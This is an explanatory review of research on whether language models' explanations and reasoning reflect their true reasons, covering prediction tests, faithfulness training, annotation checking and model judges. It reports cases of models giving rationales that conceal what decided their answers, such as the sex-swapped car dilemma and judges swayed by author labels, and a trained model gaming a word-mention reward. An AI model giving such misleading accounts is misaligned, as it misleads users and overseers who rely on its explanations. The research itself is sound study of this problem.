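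In the Qwen 3 family, the share of errors removed rose steadily with model size, from 11.0% to 35.6%, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. GPT-5.2 did no better when it reasoned for longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better. For Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user was more useful than the reasoning trace, which was over five times as long. A short rationale may be a better guide to how the model will treat similar cases, though the trace may still be a better place to look for a hidden cue.

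Random variation, the first of Herrewijnen and colleagues' concerns, explains less than half of the errors that remain. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B many times on the same questions and calculated that an ideal predictor, which always guesses the model's most common answer, would remove 77.8% of the errors. The explanations removed 35.6%.

Some explanations are also bad in ways the averages don't show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6 to 9% for the commercial models they list. The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

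One case with GPT-5.2 is hard to excuse in that way. A car had to continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle applied equally to both versions, so it can't have determined the answers.

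Of the seven subjects, explanations helped least on moral dilemmas. They removed an average of only 6.0% of prediction errors there, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, and the Gemma 3 models' explanations made predictions worse. The researchers found little sign that models systematically hide social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the two people differed in education or occupation, but differences in race, sex or age did not change the risk. The explanations seem to have failed mainly because the models described their use of relevant information poorly. The models had no clear reason to misreport anything in these tasks, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether useful explanations would remain useful if a model had such a reason.

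## Can models be trained to give truer rationales with their labels?

Training can improve a model's scores on faithfulness tests, sometimes by a lot, but most of the gain tends to be on the test used for training and similar tests.

The main difficulty is that fine-tuning needs examples of the desired output, and nobody has examples of a model's true reasons. Human rationales only teach a model how people justify an answer. True reasons also vary between models. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that an inserted word that changes one model's label may not change another's. Researchers would therefore have to rebuild a dataset of true reasons for every model, and again whenever training changed that model.

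Researchers therefore train on substitutes, such as the input words that a label seems to depend on, or the result of a faithfulness test.

### Building the rationale from selected words

An early attempt was RExC, which Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*. It works in five steps:

1. It selects some words of the input.
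2. A separate model of everyday knowledge produces short facts about those words.
3. RExC selects the facts that seem relevant.
4. It writes a rationale from those facts and the input.
5. It predicts the label from the hidden state of the finished rationale, together with the input.

For one CoS-E question, RExC selected words including "boredom", chose the fact that music alleviates boredom, and wrote "Music can alleviate boredom when you are alone at home". The best earlier model wrote "People listen to music".

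RExC is still trained on correct labels and human rationales. Its label accuracy was 92.9% on e-SNLI and 83.6% on CoS-E, compared with 92.1% and 81.0% for WT5. Human ratings of the rationales on e-SNLI rose from 85.3 to 94.9 out of 100, but those ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Majumder and colleagues tested faithfulness with Wiegreffe and colleagues' noise and masking tests, which RExC passed. The ordinary T5 model had passed them too, so the results don't show that selecting words made the rationales truer. The model can also choose a label without relying on the rationale's wording, because its last step uses the input and a hidden state that may hold more information than the words express.

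In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), Yuan, Sun and colleagues first train T5 or BART to predict only labels. They use its attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, to extract the most important words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. They then train a second model to write the label and the rationale, with an extra layer that passes information between the selected words. The selected words describe the first model's decision, not that of the second model, which the rationale is supposed to describe.

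The researchers scored this method, G-Tex, with the word-insertion test, which they had not used in training. Among e-SNLI items whose label changed, the share with at least one explanation that left out the inserted word fell from 47.7% for ordinarily fine-tuned T5-large to 33.3% for G-Tex with pairs of phrases. Label accuracy rose from 84.5% to 90.0%. But the baseline was weak. Wiegreffe and colleagues had reached 90.8% with a T5 model less than a third of the size, so part of the improvement may come from better training in general.

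The largest gain Yuan and colleagues report is for BART on ComVE, where unfaithful items fell by 12.2 percentage points as a share of all items. That share also falls when insertions change fewer labels. Among items whose label did change, the unfaithful share fell only from 91.1% to 87.9%. Dividing the unfaithful share of all items by the unfaithful share of changed items shows that insertions changed the label for about 77% of items before and 66% after. If that rate had stayed at 77%, the gain would have been about 2.5 points. Most of the reported improvement therefore came from steadier labels, which are useful but don't make an explanation truer.

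The effect on accuracy was also uneven. BART's accuracy on ECQA fell from 56.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 44.4% with pairs of phrases.

### Training on constructed explanations

Instead of collecting explanations from people, researchers can construct them from the model's own behavior. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this for two Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each input x with predicted label ŷ, they replaced one word w at a time with a "[REDACTED]" marker and measured its influence:

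I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

They then turned the most influential word into an explanation in one of three styles. For the text "I hate waking up early", which the model labels "negative", the word is "hate", and the three explanations are:

- **Attribution:** "hate"
- **Redaction:** the same sentence with "hate" replaced by the marker
- **Counterfactual:** "I love waking up early", where the model itself suggested the new word

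They trained each model on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original instruction training so that it wouldn't forget other tasks. An explanation passed the test if removing the listed word, or using the edited sentence, changed the model's label. This table shows the percentage that passed before and after training for the 13B model:

| Style | Sentiment140 (tweets) | SNLI (inference) | AGNews (news topics) |
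|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redaction | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Counterfactual | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

The attribution scores are low partly because removing a single word often can't change the label. On Sentiment140, even the constructed explanations passed only 34.2% of the time for the 7B model. With two possible labels, choosing a different word could not raise that rate, so the trained 7B model's 30.0% was close to the maximum.

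For attribution and redaction, the test is almost the same as the rule that produced the training data, since both remove a word and check the model's prediction. The models therefore learned to predict the result of an experiment on themselves, which is useful to a reader. But they may have done so by learning which words usually matter in a task. The 13B model's successful explanations most often named words like "not", "hate" and "love" for sentiment, and words like "Iraq", "Google" and "Stocks" for news. Doi and colleagues take the change in vocabulary between tasks as a sign that the model didn't rely on a fixed trick. But those words would influence almost any classifier for these tasks, so the model could pick them without using any information about its own decision.

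Some of the gains carried over to other settings, although none of the three styles is a free-text rationale. Attribution training on Sentiment140 raised the pass rate for attribution by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on AGNews. Training in the other two styles didn't reliably help on new tasks. Training in one style also improved the others, especially on Sentiment140, where a model trained to list important words became better at editing a sentence to change its label. When the models could use several words, only attribution training helped consistently across word counts.

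Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in label accuracy, but their figures include some large drops. Attribution training lowered the 13B model's accuracy from 81.5% to 59.7% on AGNews and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI, though it raised accuracy from 71.2% to 78.8% on Sentiment140. Such drops may also affect the faithfulness score. If training makes a model less sure of its labels, removing almost any word will change them more often, and more explanations will pass. This can't explain every gain, since counterfactual training on AGNews raised the pass rate from 4.9% to 41.7% while accuracy stayed at about 82%. Measuring how often removing random words changes the label, before and after training, would show how much of the attribution gain comes from labels becoming easier to change.

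Using a larger model can also give a similar gain without this training. On Sentiment140, the untrained 13B model passed the counterfactual test more often (30.3%) than the trained 7B model (24.1%). *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports a correlation of 0.87 between model size and the rate of successful edits.

### Rewarding explanations that pass a test

The next methods let a model write its own explanations and use a test to choose between them. Admoni and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to favor the preferred one. They took five explanations of the same answer and compared the input words that were important to each explanation with those that were important to the answer. They used the explanation with the closest match as the preferred text and the one with the worst match as the rejected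 text.

For the larger Llama model on ECQA, with importance measured by LIME, training on both good and bad explanations raised the average correlation from 0.18 to 0.21, while label accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11, so the bad examples were evidently necessary too. Training on both hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B, whose correlation for the worst of five explanations went from 0.1083 to 0.1087.

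These gains carried over to other datasets but mostly not to other attribution methods. LIME and layer integrated gradients ranked the same explanation best out of five only about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Training a model to score well on one method therefore would not be expected to improve its score on the other by much.

Cheah and colleagues turned the word-insertion test into a reward for free-text explanations. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which wrote the label first. For each item, I is 1 if the insertion changes the label, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. The reward is

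r = 1[M = I]

so the model gains by mentioning insertions that mattered and leaving out those that didn't. The insertions were either random adjectives and adverbs or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always suggested a wrong answer. The model wrote 16 explanations per prompt, and the training algorithm, GRPO, made those with above-average rewards more likely. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the label, so always or never mentioning them would earn an average reward of 0.5 and a correlation of zero.

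The researchers scored the models by phi-CCT, the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset. This is nearly the same quantity they had rewarded in training. They trained the models on e-SNLI and Social IQa, a dataset of questions about social situations, and tested them on two datasets not used in training, ComVE and StrategyQA.

| Insertion and model | Test items from the training datasets | New datasets |
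|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random words, Qwen | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Opinions, Llama | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Opinions, Qwen | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

Only Qwen's training on opinions transferred fully to new datasets, although Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent. For random words, both final scores on the new datasets are below 0.1, with margins of error of about 0.07.

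Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. The researchers emphasize a score of 0.178 for Llama, which they attribute to a model trained on random words and tested on opinions. They find this result surprising and think it suggests an abstract rule about disclosure. But their results table lists that score for the model trained on opinions and tested on random words. For the model trained on random words and tested on opinions, the score rose only from 0.038 to 0.057.

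The reward seems to teach something that simpler training doesn't. The researchers also fine-tuned models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their label. When the insertions were random words, the correlation between Qwen's answers and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 on test items. But the fine-tuned models still didn't mention the influential words in their explanations, so a model may be able to detect an influence without disclosing it.

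The study doesn't report the effect on label accuracy. The training loss covers only the explanation, but the same parameters produce the label, so training could change it too. The researchers also computed I only once, before training. If the labels change, the reward is based on decisions the model no longer makes.

### Learning the test instead of the reason

An example from Cheah and colleagues shows how a model can earn a reward for mentioning a word, regardless of what its explanation means. In the question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase. Llama originally chose the option that Remy would give directions in an organized fashion. After the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized", it chose the option about making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are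 accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains "tutorially", but it doesn't give the word as a reason for the change, and it contradicts the model's choice.

The other example has the opposite problem. A premise describes a model posing as a soccer player, and the hypothesis says that she is "smilingly doing a shoot". Inserting "smilingly" changed Qwen's label from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, Qwen explained that the hypothesis introduces the idea of smiling, which the premise doesn't mention. This explains the change well, but it got no reward because it says "smiling" instead of "smilingly". A version of Qwen trained on opinions gave much the same reason using the exact word, and got the reward.

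The researchers checked whether training had taught the model to game the reward by shortening its explanations or copying from the prompt. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they mentioned no insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to contain a wrong mention, but they also give readers less context. The researchers found no significant increase in copying.

Opinions allow another shortcut. They always suggest a wrong answer, so a model whose label matches the suggestion has probably changed its answer because of it. A model could therefore learn to mention the teacher whenever its label agrees with the teacher's, without any information about what it would otherwise have answered. Random words don't suggest an answer, which may be why training on them carried over so poorly. Giving a different model the same prompt and label, and asking it whether the opinion had an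 effect, would show how well this shortcut works. A correct disclosure would be valuable to users whether or not the model relied on the shortcut.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for writing faithful reasoning before its answer. A second model, the simulator, reads a question with the first model's reasoning and answer, then predicts what the first model would answer to a changed version of the question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. In one set of experiments, the changed version removes a cue from the question, such as a professor's opinion. In another, a language model writes a related question as the changed version, for example by replacing "most" with "least".

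If the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts. Training then raises the probability of the successful versions and lowers that of the failures. Rewriting led to a score of 81% on cues absent from training, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning alone. The score is the geometric mean of the share of influential cues that the simulator detects and the share of other cues that it correctly dismisses.

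For gpt-oss-120b on inference items, training raised detection of influential cues from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across four datasets, the combined score rose by 31 to 48 points. Label accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 points, but Hase and Potts think they could avoid this by also rewarding correct answers.

In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last donut was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned her opinion but justified "no" by calling the act minor, without admitting that the opinion had influenced it. After training, the model first argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". This disclosure is useful because the model answers "yes" when she doesn't give her opinion. But the training only checks whether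 the reasoning predicts that other answer, not whether the model originally reached "yes" and then deferred, as the new reasoning describes. Because the reasoning comes before the answer, training may also have made the model decide this way. A rationale can become truer because the decision changes to match it, which is impossible when the label comes first.

The gains were much smaller on the related questions, where a model can't succeed by learning to acknowledge a cue. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more predictable answers, not from the reasoning. Training on cues didn't improve results on related questions, or vice versa. Training also helped less with cues that argue against an answer. In a test with Qwen3-235B, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer but only from 53% to 57%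 for cues against one.

### Does one kind of faithfulness improve another?

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training a model on one faithfulness test improves its results on others, as it should if they all measure the same property. The researchers used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets. They sampled several chains of thought per question, scored them on one test, trained the model to make the best chain more likely relative to the worst, and measured the change on other tests. Four tests alter the text of the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with filler, or rewording it. If the reasoning is faithful, the first three changes should make the answer less probable, and rewording should leave it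 unchanged. A fifth test makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind individual steps and checks whether the answer changes.

Training on one of the four text tests improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, compared with 72 expected by chance. Training on the unlearning test was more reliable, improving one of the text tests or CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 comparisons. CC-SHAP compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the reasoning. The gains were small, averaging 0.020 with DPO on scores with a maximum of 1. Accuracy rose by an average of 6.3 points with DPO on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and hardly changed on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

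Training that improves a model's score on one test can lower its score on another. Training on inserted mistakes made the rewording score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that models score higher on most of the text tests when their answers change with the reasoning, but higher on the rewording test when their answers stay the same. Their attempt to combine separately trained models supports this. For Llama on OpenBookQA, adding together the parameter changes from two of the trainings raised the score for cutting the reasoning short from 0.12 to as much as 0.38. But every combination did worse on rewording than the untrained model. A model would do well on three of these tests if its answer changed with any change in its reasoning, including changes that don't affect the meaning.

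The researchers also compared the model's reasoning before and after training. In one example, the question was about a good strategy to improve health, and the prompt included the fact that rest is good for health. Before training, the model chose a spa trip but wrote that its benefits might not amount to better health. After training, it linked the spa trip to rest and to the given fact. Most of the gains shared by several text tests came from such closer agreement between reasoning and answer. Training a model only to write more convincing justifications would also produce this agreement.

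Sun and colleagues trained on five tests of causal faithfulness, and CC-SHAP scores generally improved too. They left out tests with hidden cues because the results depend so much on how one identifies an acknowledgment. Their study therefore doesn't show whether making an answer depend more on its reasoning also makes a model more likely to disclose that a professor's hint influenced it. A hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it, so a model's answers could come to depend more on its reasoning without the model disclosing hints more often.

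## How well do these rationales serve annotation and the people who check it?

Annotation, the labeling of texts in bulk, is a natural use for a self-rationalizing model. Companies need labeled texts to train and test classifiers, and schools need pupils' mistakes marked. People usually check only a small part of the model's output, and the reason it attaches to each label is supposed to make that checking easier.

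### Checking a support-chat classifier

Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier*, describes a company whose classifier sorts Russian-language support requests into about 250 intents, such as "Get product pricing". Human annotators regularly check its predictions, and their answers become new training data. Tsymbalov tried replacing them with a language model that works through each request as follows:

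1. The classifier predicts an intent for the request.
2. A search system finds related documents in the company's knowledge base.
3. A program builds a prompt from the request, the documents and a description of the intent, with examples of requests that fit it and requests that don't.
4. The language model reasons step by step in a separate block. The prompt tells it to explain unfamiliar words and not to imagine information on the client's behalf.
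5. The model answers "yes" if the intent fits and "no" if it doesn't, and a program extracts the answer.

Tsymbalov suggests using the model's reasoning to revise the prompt, or having a second model check that reasoning. It could also help settle disagreements between annotators. Suppose a client writes "Tell me about product 'apple' before I order." One annotator chooses "Get product pricing" because the client is about to buy something, and another chooses "Get product details" because the question is general. A supervisor who reads these reasons, and not just the labels, can see that the guidelines don't cover general questions from people about to order, and can add a rule for them.

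The supervisor can judge the argument on its merits, so for this purpose it hardly matters whether a reason correctly describes how the model chose its label. This matters much more when developers want to correct the model. If the model actually chose "Get product pricing" because that intent came first in a list, rewriting the intent's description may not change anything.

Tsymbalov tested the system by comparing its answers with those of highly qualified experts, who were too expensive to use regularly. The benchmark had 18,000 yes-or-no items. In this table, "answer only" means the model answered without reasoning first.

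| Annotator | Agreement with experts | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular human annotators | 80.2% | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning first | 87.1% | 97.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answer only | 86.4% | 97.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning first | 80.6% | 87.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, answer only | 79.8% | 88.4% | 56.1% |

Llama catches fewer than half of the classifier's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main point of checking a classifier. Its overall agreement is higher than the human annotators' because it answers "yes" to nearly everything.

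The agreement figures also don't seem to come from the same mix of items. If c is the share of predictions that the experts considered correct, then

agreement = c · (correct accepted) + (1 − c) · (wrong caught)

Solving this for c gives about 60% for the humans, 80% for Llama with reasoning and 72% for Qwen with reasoning. Tsymbalov doesn't explain the difference. If 60% of the predictions had been correct for the models too, and each model still accepted correct predictions and caught wrong ones at the same rates, agreement would be about 77% for Llama and 78% for Qwen, both lower than the humans' 80%. The last two columns are therefore a better starting point for comparing annotators than the first.

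Writing the reasoning first made little difference to Llama. It helped Qwen catch 7 percentage points more of the wrong predictions, but Qwen was still far behind the people. The models did worse on a harder version of the task, in which they chose among the classifier's five most likely intents or declined to choose. When they chose an intent, five models that reasoned first agreed with the experts 40% to 54% of the time. Human annotators agreed 70% of the time, not counting items they marked as having several intents.

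#### Reasons and confidence scores

Reasoning before answering made Qwen's confidence scores less useful for deciding which items people should check. If a model answers with a single token, a developer can use the probability of that token as a confidence score and send the doubtful items to people. With Qwen, a threshold on this score kept 54% of the items, accepting 85.2% of the correct predictions and catching 85.6% of the wrong ones. Tsymbalov then let the model reason first, deleted any arguments that directly mentioned the answer, and applied a threshold to the probability of the answer that followed. This kept 47% of the items, accepting 72.9% of the correct predictions and catching 82.0% of the wrong ones.

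The reasoning had pushed most probabilities close to 0 or 1, even when that reasoning was wrong. Siegel and colleagues saw a similar shift in label probabilities when explanations came first. A model that has just written an argument for "yes" will give "yes" a high probability, so the probability no longer identifies the items that need a second look. A developer who wants both an explanation and a useful probability could ask for the bare answer in one call, use its probability to decide which items people should check, and ask for the reasoning in another call. If the two calls give different answers, that is another reason to check the item.

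Tsymbalov's final system averages the answer probabilities of Llama and Qwen, without writing reasons, and sends uncertain items to people. It handles 65% of the yes-or-no items and agrees with the experts on 83.3% of them, compared with 81.7% for human annotators on the same share of the data.

The reasons were still useful as training material. Tsymbalov fine-tuned Qwen on reasoning from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, keeping only the examples where the reasoning reached the experienced annotators' answer. When the fine-tuned Qwen answered without reasoning, it caught 88.7% of the wrong predictions, up from 58.2%. It also accepted fewer of the correct ones (81.3%, down from 97.1%), so part of the change is that Qwen rejected more predictions overall.

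### Grading pupils' mistakes

Grading should include an explanation, since a pupil who is told only "Preposition Error" may not learn much. *FEANEL* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,000 English essays, half by elementary school pupils and half by secondary school pupils. Teachers corrected the essays and gave each of roughly 8,700 mistakes one of 29 types, a severity from 1 to 5 and a written explanation. The models received the essays with the corrections and had to supply the type, severity and explanation.

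By default, the models wrote the severity and type before the explanation, but the researchers also tested GPT-4o with the explanation first. They used a short prompt that only lists the error types and a detailed one that defines each type and gives an example. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the right type.

| Prompt and pupils | Type before explanation | Explanation before type |
|---|---|---|
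| Short, elementary | 61.7% | 62.0% |
| Short, secondary | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Detailed, elementary | 66.6% | 65.9% |
| Detailed, secondary | 72.0% | 72.6% |

Moving the explanation changed accuracy by less than one point, and not always in the same direction. The accuracy results therefore don't support Ye and colleagues' description of language models as sensitive to the order of the subtasks. The order had a slightly larger effect on their other score for error types, which gives rare types as much weight as common ones, but the direction of that effect also varied. The detailed prompt helped far more, raising accuracy by about 4 to 5 points. For someone with limited time to improve an annotator like this one, writing definitions and examples would be more useful than experimenting with the order of the fields.

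Longer reasoning before the whole answer also seems to improve accuracy more than changing where the explanation appears. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.3 to 6.8 points more accurate with its reasoning mode on, depending on the prompt and the pupils, but its explanations weren't clearly more similar to the teachers'.

#### When the reason and the label disagree

One pupil wrote "Mr. Cool Clothes Store's clothes is very check now", which a teacher corrected to "are very cheap now". The teachers classified this as a subject-verb agreement error. GPT-4o mislabeled it as a "Verb Choice Error", but then correctly explained that "is" doesn't agree with the plural subject "clothes". A checker who reads both the label and the explanation can see the mistake at once. A program could find many such cases by using another model to identify the error type each explanation describes, then comparing it with the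 label.

On the same sentence, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake that is harder to catch. It chose "PoS Confusion Error" and explained that "check" is a verb or a noun, while the sentence needs an adjective. The explanation is true and seems to fit the label, but under the guidelines this label applies only to words with the same root, like "beauty" and "beautiful", and "check" and "cheap" don't share one. A checker who has only the label and the explanation would probably accept the answer. To catch the mistake, the checker needs to have the guidelines at hand and know them well.

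So a reason can expose a wrong label when the two conflict, but not when the model has misunderstood the label and explains it consistently. A model that learns to make its reasons agree with its labels will make fewer mistakes like GPT-4o's here, or at least fewer visible ones. If its labels don't improve, the checker will find it harder to spot the wrong ones.

### What decides a model judge's verdict

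Developers also use language models as judges, to decide which of two texts is better. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant information about the texts changes the verdict and the explanation. They use the term "rationalization bias" for cases where a judge gives a plausible explanation based on features that didn't decide its verdict.

In most of their experiments, the judges compared two summaries that the same language model had written with the same meaning but different wording. There was hardly anything to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The researchers then varied the information shown with the summaries:

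- **Blind:** no labels
- **Truth:** labels that present one summary as the work of a language model ("LLM") and the other as the work of an older summarization program ("TradML")
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped
- **Placebo:** a credible badge that says nothing about quality
- **Reveal-After:** swapped labels first, then the original ones, with a chance to change the verdict

These names come from pairs in which an older program wrote one of the summaries. When the same language model wrote both summaries, even the "Truth" labels are partly false.

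The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The baseline prompt used the label-first order, so a judge gave its verdict and then explained it in two to four sentences. A second prompt added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under the third, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, supported them with quotations, and couldn't change them afterwards. It then scored both summaries using only the notes, and the scores determined the verdict.

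The table gives the range across the five judges, out of 1,000 comparisons each.

| Information shown | Verdict first: chose summary 1 | Evidence first: called it a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 460–550 | 824–937 |
| Truth (summary 1 marked "LLM") | 750–1,000 | 825–925 |
| Placebo | 230–1,000 | 816–928 |

Without labels, the verdict-first judges chose each summary about half the time. They never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. With labels, three of the five chose the summary marked "LLM" in all 1,000 comparisons. Since the texts were the same in both conditions, the labels must have decided a large share of these verdicts. An explanation that praises the chosen summary's coverage or style may describe it accurately, but it doesn't give the reason for the choice.

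When the labels were swapped and then corrected, the verdict-first judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, and the evidence-first judges changed 5% to 22%. This is the study's most striking result, but it is hard to interpret. Mistral, for example, chose summary 1 in all 1,000 comparisons with the original labels and in all 1,000 with the swapped ones. If the labels alone determined its verdicts, the correction shouldn't have changed any of them, but it changed 76%. Some judges may change their verdicts after any correction, as if it implied that their first answer was wrong. Asking them again without correcting the labels would show how often their verdicts change anyway. The paper's main text interprets the swapped-label results as negligible anchoring, but its appendix interprets them as strong anchoring.

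The evidence-first judges were much steadier, partly because they called most pairs a tie. A tie is the right answer for these pairs, but pairs like these can't show whether such a judge would still recognize a better summary. The tests also used only small models, and the results are given without margins of error.

#### Did the explanations follow the labels?

Tapwal and colleagues also examined cases in which the labels didn't change the verdict, to see whether they changed the explanation. Their measure of the difference between two explanations is

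δ = (1 − cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine similarity of the explanations' embeddings. They report average differences of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges rewrote their explanations substantially. But a value of 0.75 requires a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very unusual for two explanations of the same comparison. In the paper's other experiments, the values of this measure range from 0.08 to 0.28. The higher figures may be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, which the paper also defines.

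They also measured how often an explanation's wording was closer to a description of the summary the label favored than to a description of the other one. The share was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama, and at most 0.10 for the other three judges. Guessing would score about 0.5, so these figures are hard to interpret without scores on the same measure for explanations written without labels.

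The experiments on style are clearer. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text and checked how often the verdict and the explanation shifted to favor it.

| Prompt | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that match the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Verdict with four criteria | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Evidence first | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

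Giving the judge a list of criteria made it more susceptible to padding. The criteria probably let the judge justify an irrelevant preference for length by calling the longer text more complete. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects. Annotation guidelines usually contain criteria too, and a rationale that goes through them one by one can look thorough even if it didn't guide the decision.

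An annotator's prompt often includes details such as a text's author, its source or the label that someone else gave it. Removing any that shouldn't affect the decision takes less work than checking afterwards whether the rationales mention them.

### What readers prefer and what they can predict

In 2022, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare GPT-3's explanations with the human-written ones in existing datasets, and the workers often preferred GPT-3's. This is partly because some of the human explanations, like those in CoS-E, are only fragments. The workers also found that GPT-3's explanations often added little new information or supported the label poorly.

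Preference measures plausibility. Sun distinguishes it from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as making a better decision. Another such goal is predicting what the model will do next, so that a checker knows which other labels to worry about.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, described earlier, a language model made these predictions, and reasoning written before the answer helped it far more than an explanation written afterwards. Llama's reasoning still gave the largest gain, 17.9 points, when DeepSeek-R1 was the predictor instead. Attribution evidence that another model had rewritten fluently helped very little, so an explanation's content seems to matter more than its fluency. Giving the predictor three influential sentences from the passage instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

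The researchers also trained a smaller model to imitate the explained model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training material. Only reasoning written before the answer consistently helped. This makes it less likely that this reasoning's advantage comes only from giving away the answer to the next question.

Reasoning can also mislead the predictor. In one case, a passage described how Kusala died after a banquet with Tugh Temür, supposedly poisoned by El Temür. The next question was who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. Without an explanation, the predictor correctly expected the model to answer "El Temür". After reading the model's reasoning about Kusala's death, it expected the model to say that the passage had no answer. The reasoning had made clear that Kusala was the victim, so the predictor expected the model to be equally careful with the next question, but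 the model confused the two men.

#### People gain confidence faster than accuracy

In an earlier study, Hong and Roth had 28 people and two language models predict GPT-4's answers. Each participant first saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question. They then predicted again, this time with GPT-4's explanation.

People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale when they saw the explanations, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could be due to chance. The explanation always came in the second round, so some of the added confidence may have come from considering the same question again.

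The two language models gained far more from the explanations, about 15 points for the stronger one and 31 for the weaker. Some of this gain may have come from the models answering more often. On one type of question, the weaker model's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, worse than chance, which suggests that it often gave no prediction. The models were also poor substitutes for people, since their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. The later comparison therefore calls for caution too, because only language models made the predictions.

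The two studies also had different results on whether reasoning should come before or after the answer. In the earlier one, reasoning written before the answer helped the language models no more than an explanation written afterwards (14.9 points against 15.6 for the stronger model). That study used general knowledge questions with only two possible answers. The later one used questions about a passage, many of them unanswerable, so a model's reasoning could show which facts it had and hadn't found. The task probably also affects how much an explanation helps people predict an annotator's labels.

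The participants' comments help explain why their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Some explanations stated a rule that also covered the changed question. One mentioned a national program that provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the answer about guaranteed school lunches. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One participant changed a correct prediction after reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, taking it to mean that the model would label police work dangerous.

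### Catching wrong labels or accepting them

A checker usually decides whether one label is right, which is easier than predicting a model's next answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to this with 208 people. Each person assessed eight claims that a language model had judged true or false. Half of the model's verdicts were wrong, but the participants didn't know which. For each claim, they had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open two evidence documents that the model had also used.

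One group received explanations of the verdict. For the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build, the model's verdict was "false", and the explanation was that the claim distorts a quotation, which says that a windmill on a good site can generate that much energy within three years. A second group received explanations of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence and the claim agreed or conflicted. A third group received only the verdict and a certainty score.

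| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
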